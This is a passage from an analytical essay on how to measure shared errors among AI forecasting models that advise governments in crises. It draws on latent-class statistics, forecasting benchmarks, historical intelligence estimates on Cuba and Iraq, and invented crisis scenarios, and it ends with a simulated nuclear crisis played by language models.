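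The difficulty grows when the tester does not know which models' errors are correlated. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, showed that assuming the wrong pattern of correlation biases the estimated error rates, and that with only a few tests the data may not reveal which pattern is right. *Latent Class Analysis*, a review of methods for diagnosing the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, reports that telling two such patterns apart is typically very difficult with ten or fewer tests. A government that consulted ten models would therefore have much the same difficulty working out how their errors are correlated.

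A later simulation study, *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues, 2026), compared several remedies. Allowing for correlation between tests reduced the bias substantially when the researchers specified the right pairs in advance. Raising the sample from 2,000 patients to 5,000 barely changed the bias of the analysis that assumed independence. When the researchers allowed every pair of five tests to be correlated among both sick and healthy patients, the calculation failed to converge on reliable estimates in 22% of data sets, and in roughly half at the largest sample size.

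Doctors can sometimes use biology to identify which pairs of tests make correlated errors, since two tests that detect the same antibody will probably fail together. People who test language models know less about how the models work. They might guess that a distilled model shares its teacher's errors, but Kohli's three most strongly correlated pairs each combined models from different companies.

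A fault that every model shares is even harder to find. If X and Y share a fault that Z lacks, the extra agreement between X and Y at least shows that the pair is unusual. But if all ten models treat every large exercise as cover for an attack, no pair stands out. A latent-class analysis can then fit the answers well by treating the size of the exercise as the hidden truth, and every model will appear accurate. State B has most reason to worry about this kind of fault, because State A's adviser would have it too.

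### What outside calibration buys

The proof by Chen and colleagues depends on the possibility that the models' answers have no connection with the truth. Evidence from outside the unresolved questions can rule this out. If testers have checked a model against known answers and can guarantee a minimum accuracy, that guarantee limits how far its answers can be from the truth, without any assumption about independence.

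Suppose a model says yes on 50 of 100 files. Earlier testing has established that it says yes to at least 80% of the questions whose true answer is yes, and no to at least 80% of those whose true answer is no. Let T be the number of files whose true answer is yes. The model must have said yes to at least 0.8T of them, but it said yes only 50 times:

0.8T ≤ 50, so T ≤ 62.5

It must also have said no to at least 80% of the other files, and it said no 50 times:

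0.8(100 − T) ≤ 50, so T ≥ 37.5

The true share of yes answers is therefore between 0.375 and 0.625. In general, if w is the model's rate of yes answers, and a and b are its guaranteed minimum rates of being right when the truth is yes and when it is no, the true share lies between (w + b − 1) / b and w / a, with any limit below 0 replaced by 0 and any limit above 1 replaced by 1. No narrower range is possible from these three numbers. The range has width because the 80% rates are minimums. If the model were known to be right exactly 80% of the time in both cases, the true share would have to be 0.5.

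With several models, the tester calculates a range for each one and keeps the part where all the ranges overlap. Chen and colleagues did this for the 1,000 labeled items, using cautious estimates of the three models' accuracy. The resulting range for the share of toxic items was 46.8% to 74.4%, and the true figure was 65.0%. When they kept only the number of models that called each item toxic, not which ones, the range widened to between 30.8% and 78.8%. GPT-4 was much more accurate than Claude 2, but a vote count gives them equal weight. State B should therefore record each adviser's answer. The example somewhat favors the method, because the accuracy estimates came from the same 1,000 items as the answers.

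The same kind of guarantee limits J. Suppose State B knows that neither of its two models is wrong on more than 15 of the 100 files. Their errors then total at most 30, and since the total is also 10 + 2J,

10 + 2J ≤ 30, so J ≤ 10

The limit on each model's errors alone caps J at 15. The ten splits lower the cap to 10 because each accounts for one error that the models did not share. At least 80 of the 90 matching answers must therefore be right, though State B still cannot tell which ones. With four options instead of two, the cap returns to 15 because both models could be wrong on every split.

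An upper limit on errors cannot show that the models share any mistakes, because J could still be 0. To show that they do, State B also needs a lower limit. If it knew that each model was wrong on at least 12 files and at most 15, J would have to be between 7 and 10. If the errors were independent, J would be about 2. State B could then conclude that the models' errors on these files overlapped far more than expected by chance, without having identified any wrong answers.

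A guaranteed error rate is weaker than a guaranteed number of errors. A model that errs on 15% of questions in the long run may make more or fewer than 15 errors on a given set of 100. If its errors are independent across files, it will make 21 or fewer on about 96% of such sets. With a limit of 21 errors for each model, the cap on J rises from 10 to 16.

State B could also calibrate the models by finding the answers to some of its own files. On yes-or-no questions, both models can be wrong only where they agree, so it should choose from the 90 matching answers. Suppose investigators settled 20 of these, picked at random, and found that the models were right on all 20. If J were 12 or more, this would happen less than 4% of the time, so State B could be fairly confident that J was no higher than 11.

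According to *Evaluating Diagnostics in the Absence of a Gold Standard*, a summary from the US National Institutes of Health, Dodd and Albert followed their 2004 warning with a study in which researchers knew the truth for a small percentage of patients. With these verified cases, the estimated error rates hardly depended on which pattern of correlation the researchers had assumed.

Zhang and Martinez got a similar result with language models. In the 35 settings where the models accepted right answers more often than wrong ones, revealing the true labels of 10% of items cut the average error in the estimated share of correct answers from 12.2 to 2.7 percentage points. The labeled items had almost the same mix of right and wrong answers as the full set, so a random sample would probably have helped less. The labels did not improve the classification of the remaining items, because knowing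 the truth about one item reveals little about another.

State B cannot choose which files to verify. Questions about troop movements resolve much sooner than questions about intentions, so the files with known answers are unlikely to be a random sample of the archive. If State B takes its 15-error limit from resolved questions (the subject of the next section), the cap of 10 holds for unresolved questions only if the models are at least as accurate on those.

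## Resolved forecasts as stand-ins

State B may never learn what State A's leaders intended, but it can ask its advisers other questions about the same border and learn the answers within weeks. Testers use questions with known answers, called resolved proxies, to estimate how models err on similar questions that never resolve. If two models keep getting the same proxies wrong, they may also share mistakes about intent. The likelihood depends on how closely the proxies resemble the judgment they replace.

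### From intent to indicators

For the question "Does State A's leadership intend to attack?", State B's tester could proceed as follows:

1. List events that are much more likely before an attack than during an exercise, such as a call-up of reservists or the arrival of field hospitals.
2. Turn each event into a question with a threshold, a deadline and a source that will settle it. For example, "Will commercial satellite images show at least two field hospitals within 50 kilometres of the border by day 30?"
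3. Give both models the same file and record their forecasts before the answers exist.
4. After the deadline, have someone who has not seen the forecasts establish what happened.
5. Score the forecasts and count the questions that both models got wrong.
6. Repeat this in other crises, and use the joint error rate as an estimate for the judgments that never resolve.

The simplest scoring rule counts a forecast as wrong if it fell on the wrong side of 50%. Suppose the tester has 60 resolved questions, each model was wrong on 12 of them, and both were wrong on 8. The joint error rate is about 13%, compared with the 4% expected if the errors were independent. The tester applies this rate to State B's 100 files and predicts that both models are wrong about intent in roughly 13 of them, although some of the shared errors on the resolved questions will be bad luck.

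A good indicator is much more likely under one possibility than the other. Suppose field hospitals have a 90% chance of arriving if State A intends to attack and a 10% chance if it does not. A model that puts the chance of hostile intent at 80% should forecast their arrival at 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%. If the evidence in the file supports only a 20% chance of hostile intent, the forecast should be 26%. Two models that both overestimate hostile intent will therefore overestimate the chance of field hospitals, and the tester can detect this over many similar crises because the hospitals will arrive only about a quarter of the time. Tents would be useless as an indicator because armies bring them to both exercises and invasions.

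In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) showed that software can do much of this work. Language-model agents drafted 14,073 questions from news articles and company forecasts, and other agents discarded any that looked ambiguous, trivial or hard to settle. That left 1,499 questions about the last months of 2025, including whether Poland or Romania would officially confirm a Russian drone or missile incursion. Agents then looked up the answers. They made 4 mistakes on the 100 questions that an expert forecaster also settled by hand, which took the forecaster an average of 13 minutes each.

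The agents had the most trouble establishing that something obscure had not happened. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which answered most of the questions, tended to accept a lack of search results as proof, but field hospitals can move without anyone reporting it. Gemini 3 Pro was also one of the forecasters, and a model's mistakes may go unnoticed if it settles the questions it has forecast. State B would do better to have people check the satellite images.

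### Scoring real intelligence judgments

Intelligence agencies have long doubted that anyone could score their judgments. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, answered the usual objections. A large set of probability estimates can show whether "likely" events happen more often than "unlikely" ones, even though no single estimate can be proved wrong. Scoring is also possible when every crisis is unique, because the purpose is to evaluate analysts, who make many judgments. One official had protested that nearly twenty years of American estimates contained at least 25,000 judgments, but that is only about 1,250 a year, which a handful of people could assess at one a day each.

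Friedman and Zeckhauser concede that statements about leaders' preferences and mindsets can rarely be verified, but they note that hospitals record survival rates even though other aspects of care are hard to measure. This is a good argument for scoring whatever can be scored. It helps State B less, because the judgment State B most wants to check is one of those that can rarely be verified.

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, collected 3,881 judgments from reports that a Canadian government unit covering the Middle East and Africa wrote between 2005 and 2011. They scored 1,514 of them.

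| What happened to the judgment | Approximate share of the 3,881 |
|---|---|
| Left out because it explained an event instead of forecasting one | 25% |
| Left out because it was conditional ("if X happens, Y is likely") | 15% |
| Left out because its wording was too vague for a number | 10% |
| Left out because the outcome was ambiguous | 10% |
| Left out for other reasons | 1% |
| Scored | 39% |

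They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The Canadian analysts scored 0.074, and 94% of their forecasts were on the correct side of 50%.

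About 20% of the forecasts with numbers had ambiguous outcomes, usually because the wording was imprecise and the evidence was mixed. When Mandel and Barnes added these back with partial outcomes of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, the analysts' Brier score rose to 0.090, which still looks good. The two averages imply that the ambiguous forecasts had a mean score of about 0.15, twice as bad as the clear ones. Part of that gap comes from the partial outcomes, since a 90% forecast scores 0.16 when the outcome is coded as 0.5.

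The analysts never attached numbers to their explanatory and conditional judgments, so these could not be corrected in the same way. They made up 40% of the total. State B cares most about these kinds of judgments, since it wants to know why State A moved its brigades (an explanatory question) and what State A would do after a warning (a conditional one).

### The transfer assumption

The sixth step relies on the transfer assumption, which is that models err on the unresolved questions as they do on the proxies. To estimate shared mistakes, we must also assume that the overlap between models' errors is the same on both sets of questions, in addition to each model's error rate.

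The weak point is the inference from events to purposes. Two models might have a perfect record of forecasting call-ups and field hospitals, yet both wrongly conclude that State A means to attack, because both believe that armies move hospitals only before a war. The field-hospital arithmetic exposes this shared misreading only if the models base their forecasts on their reading of intent. A model could instead forecast hospitals from how often they appeared at past exercises.

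Researchers can't test the assumption directly on questions that never resolve, but they can check whether errors stay the same across different kinds of questions that do. The largest such test, *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025), surveyed 1,894 national security officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners and collected 63,130 judgments of how likely various statements were to be true. Statements that the officials gave a 90% chance were true only 58% of the time. Being less certain about everything would have improved the scores of 96% of the officials.

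Most of the statements concerned present facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined, and 2,546 of the judgments were forecasts. The officials were overconfident about both, and somewhat more so about the future, though Friedman could not ensure that the two sets were equally hard. This shared bias gives the transfer assumption some support. But anyone can look up NATO's spending, whereas State A's president may be the only person who knows what the president intends. An average bias is also weak evidence about whether two officials get the same questions wrong.

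The Canadian analysts had the opposite bias and were less certain than their record justified. They wrote their forecasts for reports that managers and colleagues reviewed, while Friedman's officials answered a survey by intuition. The people and questions also differed, so the setting may not be the whole explanation. Still, a tester should present the proxies to models as officials will present the real questions, with the same kind of file, instructions and search tools.

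Models' errors can vary sharply between countries. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) asked two older models, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o, to say from memory whether conflicts would escalate, with 30 cases per country. In Haiti, both models predicted escalation every time and were wrong on the same 18 cases. In Colombia, both missed all six escalations. In Ethiopia, Llama predicted 9 of 11 escalations and GPT-4o predicted none. A tester who used Haiti as a proxy for Colombia would have warned officials to expect false alarms from both models instead of missed escalations.

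The overlap between models' errors can also vary by topic. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on 3,000 resolved questions from Polymarket, a betting website. On the more recent questions, the four Claude models had nearly identical Brier scores, between 0.183 and 0.192. On the 34 of these about geopolitics, their scores ranged from 0.102 to 0.229. Two models with such different scores on the same questions cannot be making the same errors. With only 34 questions, a few surprising outcomes could account for much of the gap, but the result is still a reason not to use overlap on sports and cryptocurrency questions to estimate overlap on crises.

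In its main test, *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (2026) had a system forecast whether deaths in a conflict would exceed 130% of their recent level within 14 days, using cases from five countries. It then tested the same system, without any adjustment, on 300 cases from 12 new countries. A tester could borrow this design by estimating the joint error rate in one set of crises and checking whether it holds in another. If the rate did not hold, there would be little reason to apply it to judgments about intent. If it did, the tester would have shown that the overlap in errors carries over between countries, but not that it carries over from troop movements to motives.

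### Leaked answers

Collecting forecasts before the answers exist can mean waiting months, so researchers often backtest instead, asking a model about past events while trying to keep later information from it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways this fails. A model's stated training cutoff is only a rough guide to when its training data ends. Search engines also let later knowledge through. When the researchers searched for "wuhan", limiting results to pages from before December 2018, the results featured the city's virology institute, which became famous only with the Covid-19 pandemic.

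A question can reveal its answer. Suppose a tester in 2025 asks a model to forecast, as if from 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A model that knows the date of the test can deduce the answer is no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026 and the tester could not yet have recorded a yes. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published set, and at least 10% in another, revealed their answers in a similar way.

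Leaks distort the measured overlap in errors as well as the accuracy. Suppose two models have memorized the answers to the same 40 questions out of 100, and each independently misses a third of the other 60. Each model then misses 20 questions, and they miss about 7 of the same questions. On fresh questions, the joint error rate would be 11% and phi would be 0. The leaky test gives a joint error rate of 7% and a phi of about 0.17, so the pair looks safer and more alike than it is.

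Two studies tried to account for leaked answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* flagged 27% of its questions as probably leaked because all three models had answered them correctly with near certainty. Removing those questions barely changed the average correlation between the models' errors, from 0.77 to 0.78. But this filter is crude, because it discards easy questions that had not leaked and keeps questions whose answers only one model had memorized. Li, Li and Cong instead compared events from before 2025 with events from the second half of 2025 onward, which were less likely to be in the Claude models' training data. The correlation between models' squared errors rose from 0.42 to 0.62, possibly because the models had memorized different past events but gave similarly cautious forecasts for new ones.

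### Which questions get asked

A tester who writes questions from news reports will mostly ask about things that happened, because newspapers seldom report that a border stayed quiet. Such questions can also be so specific that nobody would have thought to ask them beforehand. One in a published set asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. Other question sets can be biased toward things that don't happen. Bosse and colleagues noticed that when a question asked whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months, the answer was almost always no. Two models that both predicted that such plans would be carried out on time would share many errors on that test, but those errors might have little to do with war.

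Missing answers also affect which questions are counted. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, gave 12 models 464 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Two DeepSeek models did not answer nine questions about relations between China and Taiwan, which Lu attributes to censorship in the company's service. Dropping nine questions hardly affects an overall average, but a tester who did so when measuring how far DeepSeek's errors overlapped with an American model's would leave out the confrontation that Chinese and American officials probably care about most.

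### Many questions about few crises

Large question sets may contain only a few separate crises. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, asked models 42 checkable questions about the Middle East conflict that began in late February 2026. The questions were tied to 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March. They warn against treating the questions as a finished benchmark, partly because the right answer to some was "not yet" instead of "no." A deadline gives each question a definite answer, but if an event happens a day after the deadline, two models that foresaw it will both be marked wrong.

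The 1,499 questions from Bosse and colleagues covered a much wider range, but 121 of them were about diplomacy over the war in Gaza and 61 were about Iran's nuclear program. One question was whether at least 10 hostages would be released alive under a negotiated agreement, and another was whether at least 2,170 aid trucks would be collected from the crossings in December. An automated check rated most pairs of questions within a topic as completely different. But the check compared the questions' subject matter, and both of these outcomes could have depended on the same ceasefire.

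Suppose two advisers each judge whether State A means to attack, then derive 20 indicator forecasts from that judgment. If both misjudge State A's intent, they will share 20 mistakes, even if they reached their judgments independently. Paleka and colleagues describe how a forecaster could exploit such links. Someone unsure who will win an election could pick a winner and make every related forecast depend on that guess, which would produce a very high score half the time. Two models that did this would look nearly identical if they happened to pick the same winner and unrelated if they didn't.

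A rough formula shows how much information this costs. Suppose a test has 120 questions, with m questions about each crisis. Suppose also that, for each model, being wrong on one question about a crisis correlates at 0.7 with being wrong on another question about the same crisis. For telling whether two models' errors are related, the test is worth about as much as

120 / [1 + (m − 1) × 0.7²]

unconnected questions. The 0.7 is squared because a coincidence repeats itself only if both models' errors persist.

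| Crises | Questions about each | Equivalent number of unconnected questions | Typical size of phi from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 1 | 120 | 0.09 |
| 30 | 4 | 49 | 0.14 |
| 12 | 10 | 22 | 0.21 |
| 6 | 20 | 12 | 0.29 |

If the tester measures a phi of 0.5 across 120 separate crises, chance is a very poor explanation. If the 120 questions come from only six crises, 0.5 is less than twice what chance typically produces, and the tester can't confidently rule it out. Adding 20 more questions per crisis would barely help, because the full set would still be equivalent to only about 12 independent questions. With only one crisis, the tester can't learn how much the overlap varies between crises. The main test in *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* had 310 cases, but they came from only five countries, with 62 from each.

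A tester should therefore report the number of crises along with the number of questions, and calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole crises. It also helps to repeat the analysis with one crisis left out at a time. If the overlap disappears without Gaza, for example, it mostly reflects forecasts of that war and is weak evidence about the models in general.

### Overlap in the 2026 results

The high error correlation in the Polymarket study, like those in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, partly reflects chance in the outcomes. *TimeSeek* (2026) compared ten models with a prediction market instead of with one another. The size of a model's error correlated with the size of the market's at only 0.19 to 0.41. This suggests that human traders might be a better check on a model than a second model would be, although the studies used different questions and measures.

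Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, gave five models research prepared in advance and had them forecast 113 Metaculus questions. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 gave similar probabilities, while xAI's Grok 4 and a model trained for forecasting differed more. The researchers then looked for the best way to average five forecasts. Leaving out Grok 4 lowered the best combination's score by about 1.7 points, on a scale where a perfect forecaster scores 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1 points, because each could largely replace the other. With 113 questions and no confidence intervals, the ranking is more reliable than the exact figures.

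At least for the Brier score, the gain from averaging forecasts depends only on how much they differ, so a small gain doesn't prove that the models share mistakes. Suppose one model's forecast is 30% and another's is 50%. If the event happens, their scores average 0.37, and the average forecast of 40% scores 0.36. If it doesn't happen, their scores average 0.17, and the average forecast scores 0.16. The gain is 0.01 in both cases. Two forecasts this far apart would produce the same gain whether both were badly wrong or both were close to the best possible forecast.

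*LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) shows that good forecasters can agree closely. Seven models forecast 104 football matches before they were played, so the models could not have seen the results. Their probabilities correlated at 0.943, and averaging them hardly improved the score. Yet Gemini 3.1 Pro did about as well as the bookmakers' closing odds, which are hard to beat. The models may have agreed mainly because there was little more to know before kickoff.

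The results in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* are enough to calculate an actual joint error rate for conflict forecasts. In seven countries that get little coverage, including Burkina Faso and South Sudan, Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases and was wrong in the 157 where none occurred. GPT-4o raised a false alarm in 113 of those 157 cases and also missed 21 escalations. Both models were therefore wrong in 113 of 210 cases, or 54%, compared with the 48% expected if their errors had been independent. Although the correlation between their errors (phi) is only about 0.29, a second opinion would have been nearly worthless. Current models with a file to read should do much better than these two older models did from memory.

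In more general forecasting, the best evidence of a shared mistake is an average bias, because luck largely cancels out in an average. All three models in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* overestimated the chance of a "yes," by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The OpenAI and Google forecasters that Bosse and colleagues tested gave average forecasts between 37% and 42%, but only 29% of the events happened.

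If crisis advisers have this bias, both might overrate the chance that State A's brigades will cross. But the bias may depend on how the question is worded. Friedman gave some officials a statement, such as that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS, and gave others its opposite. The average probabilities for the two versions added up to 110%, when they should have totaled about 100%. If models behave the same way, asking both advisers whether the brigades will stay on their own side of the border would make them underrate the chance of an attack. A tester can check for this by asking half of the indicator questions in reverse.

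## Opened archives and constructed crises

Forecasts of troop movements test only indirectly how well State B's advisers read intentions. A tester can measure this more directly with past crises whose facts later came out, or with invented crises in which the tester decides what the adversary intends.

### Cuba, September 1962

In 1962, American intelligence agencies noticed a steep rise in Soviet military deliveries to Cuba. Their joint estimate of 19 September, the CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), explained the deliveries mainly as an effort to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American overthrow. The analysts saw that medium-range missiles in Cuba would give the Soviet Union a considerable military advantage, but they judged such a move "incompatible with Soviet practice to date" and thought a submarine base more likely. On 14 October, an American spy plane photographed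 the missile sites.

The photographs showed that there were missiles in Cuba, but historians took much longer to establish why. *The Perils of Analysis* (Smith, 2007) cites later historical work showing that Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev did fear an American invasion of Cuba, and that the missiles' strategic value was probably a secondary motive. The analysts were therefore largely right about the purpose of the buildup but wrong about the weapons. A test item based on this estimate should ask about purpose and weapons separately, because two models that reproduced the analysts' reasoning would both get the first question right and the second wrong.

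Whether the wrong answer was reasonable is still in dispute. Sherman Kent, who headed the office that produced the estimate, admitted the mistake in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964) but argued that the evidence had pointed the other way. Observers supplied more than a thousand pieces of information in the six months before the photographs, and the CIA's inspector general later found eight that could be related to the missiles. Kent thought that three at most should have made the analysts reconsider, and none of those had arrived by 19 September. Without direct evidence, the analysts relied on Moscow's caution in earlier crises and on American anger about Castro, which they assumed Moscow understood. In Kent's view, they missed Khrushchev's decision because they could not believe he would make such a mistake.

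Smith replies that the analysts never examined their assumption about what Moscow understood. They also apparently overlooked Khrushchev's calculation that the missiles, if operational when discovered, would deter the United States from acting. The CIA's own director, John McCone, had expected missiles since August.

Smith's criticism is a good reason to think the analysts should have been less certain, but it does not establish how much less. If two models read the September file and both put the chance of missiles at 10%, the photographs cannot show whether the file supported 10% or 40%, so they cannot show whether the models share an evidential error.

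### Iraq, October 2002

Forty years later, American agencies made the opposite mistake. They judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons program, had biological weapons and probably had up to 500 metric tons of chemical weapons. After the 2003 invasion, investigators found no evidence that Iraq had tried to restart the nuclear program after 1991, and no substantial stockpiles of biological or chemical weapons.

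The WMD Commission, which the president had asked to explain the intelligence failure on Iraq, found in its *Case Study* (2005) that analysts had mishandled evidence as well as reached wrong conclusions. It considered the initial suspicion of hidden weapons reasonable, because Saddam Hussein had used chemical weapons and concealed weapons programs before. But the suspicion hardened into a presumption, and analysts accepted evidence whose flaws they could have seen at the time. For example, most agencies thought Iraq wanted certain aluminum tubes for enriching uranium, although the tubes matched the dimensions and material of those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, analysts dismissed this as a cover story.

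Unlike the Cuban case, this one lets a tester identify a shared evidential error without relying on what investigators found after the war. The tester could give two models the tubes' specifications and the 1996 declaration, and count such an error if both models ignored the match.

The documents are less helpful on why the agencies erred and how many other services made the same mistake. Jervis and the writer Thomas Powers disagreed on both points in a 2010 exchange in The New York Review of Books, even though the truth about the weapons was known by then. Jervis called the estimate an honest error and argued that intelligence services in countries that opposed the war had reached similar conclusions. Powers blamed pressure from the White House. He denied that those other services had agreed, and noted that Germany had warned the CIA about "Curveball," the fabricator who supplied nearly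 all the information on Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons plants.

### Famous failures and ordinary cases

Both cases are famous because the agencies were wrong. Jervis (2017) observes in *The mother of all post-mortems* that successes rarely receive close scrutiny. If Saddam had had active weapons programs, few people would have noticed that the analysts were too certain and had not examined their assumptions. The historical record that testers use therefore omits most evidential errors that happened to produce the right answer.

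A test of famous failures also exaggerates how often two advisory models fail together. Suppose 5% of crises involve deception so good that each model has an 80% chance of misjudging them, and each has a 10% chance of misjudging any other crisis. Suppose also that the models err independently within each group. Both would be wrong in 0.05 × 0.8² + 0.95 × 0.1², or about 4%, of all crises. If the tester picked half the cases from the deceptive group because historians have written more about them, both would be wrong on about 33% of the test.

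A tester could also make the same analysts look complacent or alarmist by choosing failures from different years. American agencies underestimated the Soviet Union in 1962. In November 1990 they judged that Iraq probably would not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, and discovered after the Gulf War that it had been much closer. That surprise contributed to their overestimate of Iraq's weapons programs in 2002.

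The remedy is to score a whole series of judgments, including the dull ones. Miller (2021), in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, did this with 199 testable judgments from American estimates made between 1957 and 1966 about whether foreign countries intended to acquire nuclear weapons. Close to 80% were correct. According to Miller's online appendix, the analysts were right on 7 of 18 judgments in 1957 and on 33 of 36 in 1960. In the first two estimates, only 6 of the 14 events that the analysts had treated as certain occurred, but from 1960 on, 29 of 31 did. Miller concludes that the agencies learned from their early failures. For a tester, this means that even a complete series from one period can be a poor guide to the next.

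The early mistakes were mostly false alarms, and many probably came from a single belief. The 1950s estimates wrongly attributed nuclear ambitions at least twice to each of seven countries, including Canada, Sweden and Japan. Counting these as separate errors would make the evidence look stronger than it is. The same problem arises when many forecast questions concern one war.

The answer key is also debatable, because scholars disagree about which countries were pursuing nuclear weapons. When Miller replaced one published list with another, the share of correct judgments fell to 75.3%. Another 54 judgments were too vague to score. Miller also compared the later estimates for West Germany and Japan with historians' accounts and found that the analysts were mostly right for the right reasons, though the 1960 and 1961 estimates on West Germany overrated treaty restrictions and left out American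 opposition to a German bomb. A model could similarly get the right answer while misidentifying what restrained a government.

### Scoring when everyone knows the ending

Anyone looking for evidential errors in an old case has to decide what the evidence supported, and usually knows how the crisis ended. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested the effect of this knowledge in 1975, in experiments that a medical journal reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). Participants read short descriptions of events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Fischhoff told some groups that one of the outcomes had happened, and most of these groups were given a false outcome.

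In all 24 comparisons, people gave an outcome a higher probability if they believed it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. In one group, the estimated chance of a British victory rose from 34% to 57%. The reported outcome also changed which facts people considered important. Those who believed the British had won gave more weight to the statement that British officers had learned caution after early defeats.

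Some of this change may be legitimate, since an outcome can teach people something about the situation. But participants were largely unaware of the effect, and they overestimated what they would have known without being told the outcome. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an online record of replications, lists one successful replication of this work, with 890 participants, and two failed ones.

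Hindsight can also distort the file that a tester gives to the models. Suppose a historian condenses the Cuban evidence into 20 reports and includes the three that Kent thought should have stopped the analysts. Those three make up 15% of the file, but they were originally scattered among more than a thousand items. They also arrived after the estimate, so a fair test of the September judgment should leave them out. Two models that warned of missiles after reading the condensed file would have solved a much easier problem than the analysts faced. The tester should fix the cutoff date and sample the reports by a rule, without checking which ones later proved important.

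### Models that already know the history

A language model asked about Soviet ships unloading in Cuba in September 1962 can answer from its training text without judging the evidence. Miller's cases have the same weakness, since any current model has also been trained on the fact that Sweden never built a bomb. As with leaked forecasting questions, answers from memory would make the joint error rate look too low. Even in cases such as Able Archer 83, where historians still disagree, two models may repeat the version that appears most often in their training text.

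The tester can disguise the case by calling the Soviet Union "State X," moving the events to another decade and replacing the missiles with a different weapon. Changing only the names would not be enough, because a superpower secretly arming a revolutionary island near its rival's coast is easy to recognize. The tester can also ask each model afterwards which real event the file resembles and discard the cases it identifies. A stricter check is to rewrite the evidence so that it supports the opposite conclusion. A model that still gives the historical answer is probably recalling it, or at least is not responding to the file.

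Disguising a case also removes evidence. Kent's analysts relied heavily on Moscow's record in earlier crises and on the American public's attitude toward Castro, and a case about State X and its rival has neither. If a model answers differently once the names are gone, the tester cannot tell whether it no longer recalls the outcome or lacks information that a good analyst would have used. The tester could invent a history of caution for State X, but the photographs of Cuba are not evidence of what a government with that history would have done, so a thoroughly disguised case is an invented crisis with the outcome taken from 1962.

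### Crises with a known hidden truth

In an openly invented crisis, the designer sets the truth and the rules that connect it to the evidence. Suppose 30% of the states in an invented world are aggressive. An aggressive state mobilizes with probability 0.8, and any other state with probability 0.4. State A mobilizes. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives the chance that State A is aggressive:

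(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.24 / 0.52 = 0.46

If one model answers 0.70 and another 0.72, their answers are too high by 0.24 and 0.26. Both overstate what the evidence supports by a known amount, whether or not the designer made State A aggressive in this case.

Unlike an outcome, this yardstick is exact, so the tester can create hundreds of such cases and correlate the models' errors directly.

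The tester can also check whether two similar answers come from the same fault. One model might ignore how common aggressive states are and treat the two possibilities as equally likely before the mobilization. Another might account for how common they are but put the chance that a peaceful state mobilizes at 15% instead of 40%. Both would answer about 70% in the case above, but changing the share of aggressive states would change only the second model's answer.

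| Share of states that are aggressive | Correct answer | Model that ignores this share | Model that overrates mobilization as a sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 67% | 37% |
| 30% | 46% | 67% | 70% |
| 50% | 67% | 67% | 84% |
| 70% | 82% | 67% | 93% |

If most states were aggressive, the first model would underrate the danger and the second would still exaggerate it. A tester who used only the 30% case would wrongly conclude that both models had the same fault.

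A model given the three probabilities can do the arithmetic, which reveals little about how it reads a crisis. The designer could instead give it records of 100 earlier confrontations. In 30 of them the state proved aggressive, and 24 of those states had mobilized. Of the other 70, 28 had mobilized. The correct answer is still 24 out of 52, or 46%, but the model has to find the relevant records and notice that peaceful states often mobilize too. Making the file more like real intelligence makes the correct answer less exact. If a sentence such as "State A rarely bluffs" replaced the records, two careful readers could turn it into different probabilities.

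Designers can also use invented crises to answer causal questions that archives leave open. A designer can run the same crisis with and without a public warning to see whether the warning prevents an attack. If the designer also specifies State B's goals, the tester can identify decision errors by comparing the results of every option. But these answers hold only under the designer's rules. If the designer and both models share a false assumption about how governments respond to warnings, the models will appear to be right.

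### Forecasting another model's next move

Designers can avoid writing all those rules by having another language model play the adversary. In Payne's simulated nuclear crises, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. On every turn, both players assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action without seeing the other's choice.

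Those forecasts could be checked as soon as the moves were revealed, and Payne scored them. The possible actions ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war, on a scale where tactical nuclear use started at 450 points and full nuclear war was 1,000. The players saw only verbal descriptions of the actions, not their point values. In games without a deadline, Claude's forecasts missed the opponent's actual move by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. GPT-5.2 tended to underestimate how aggressive its opponents would be.

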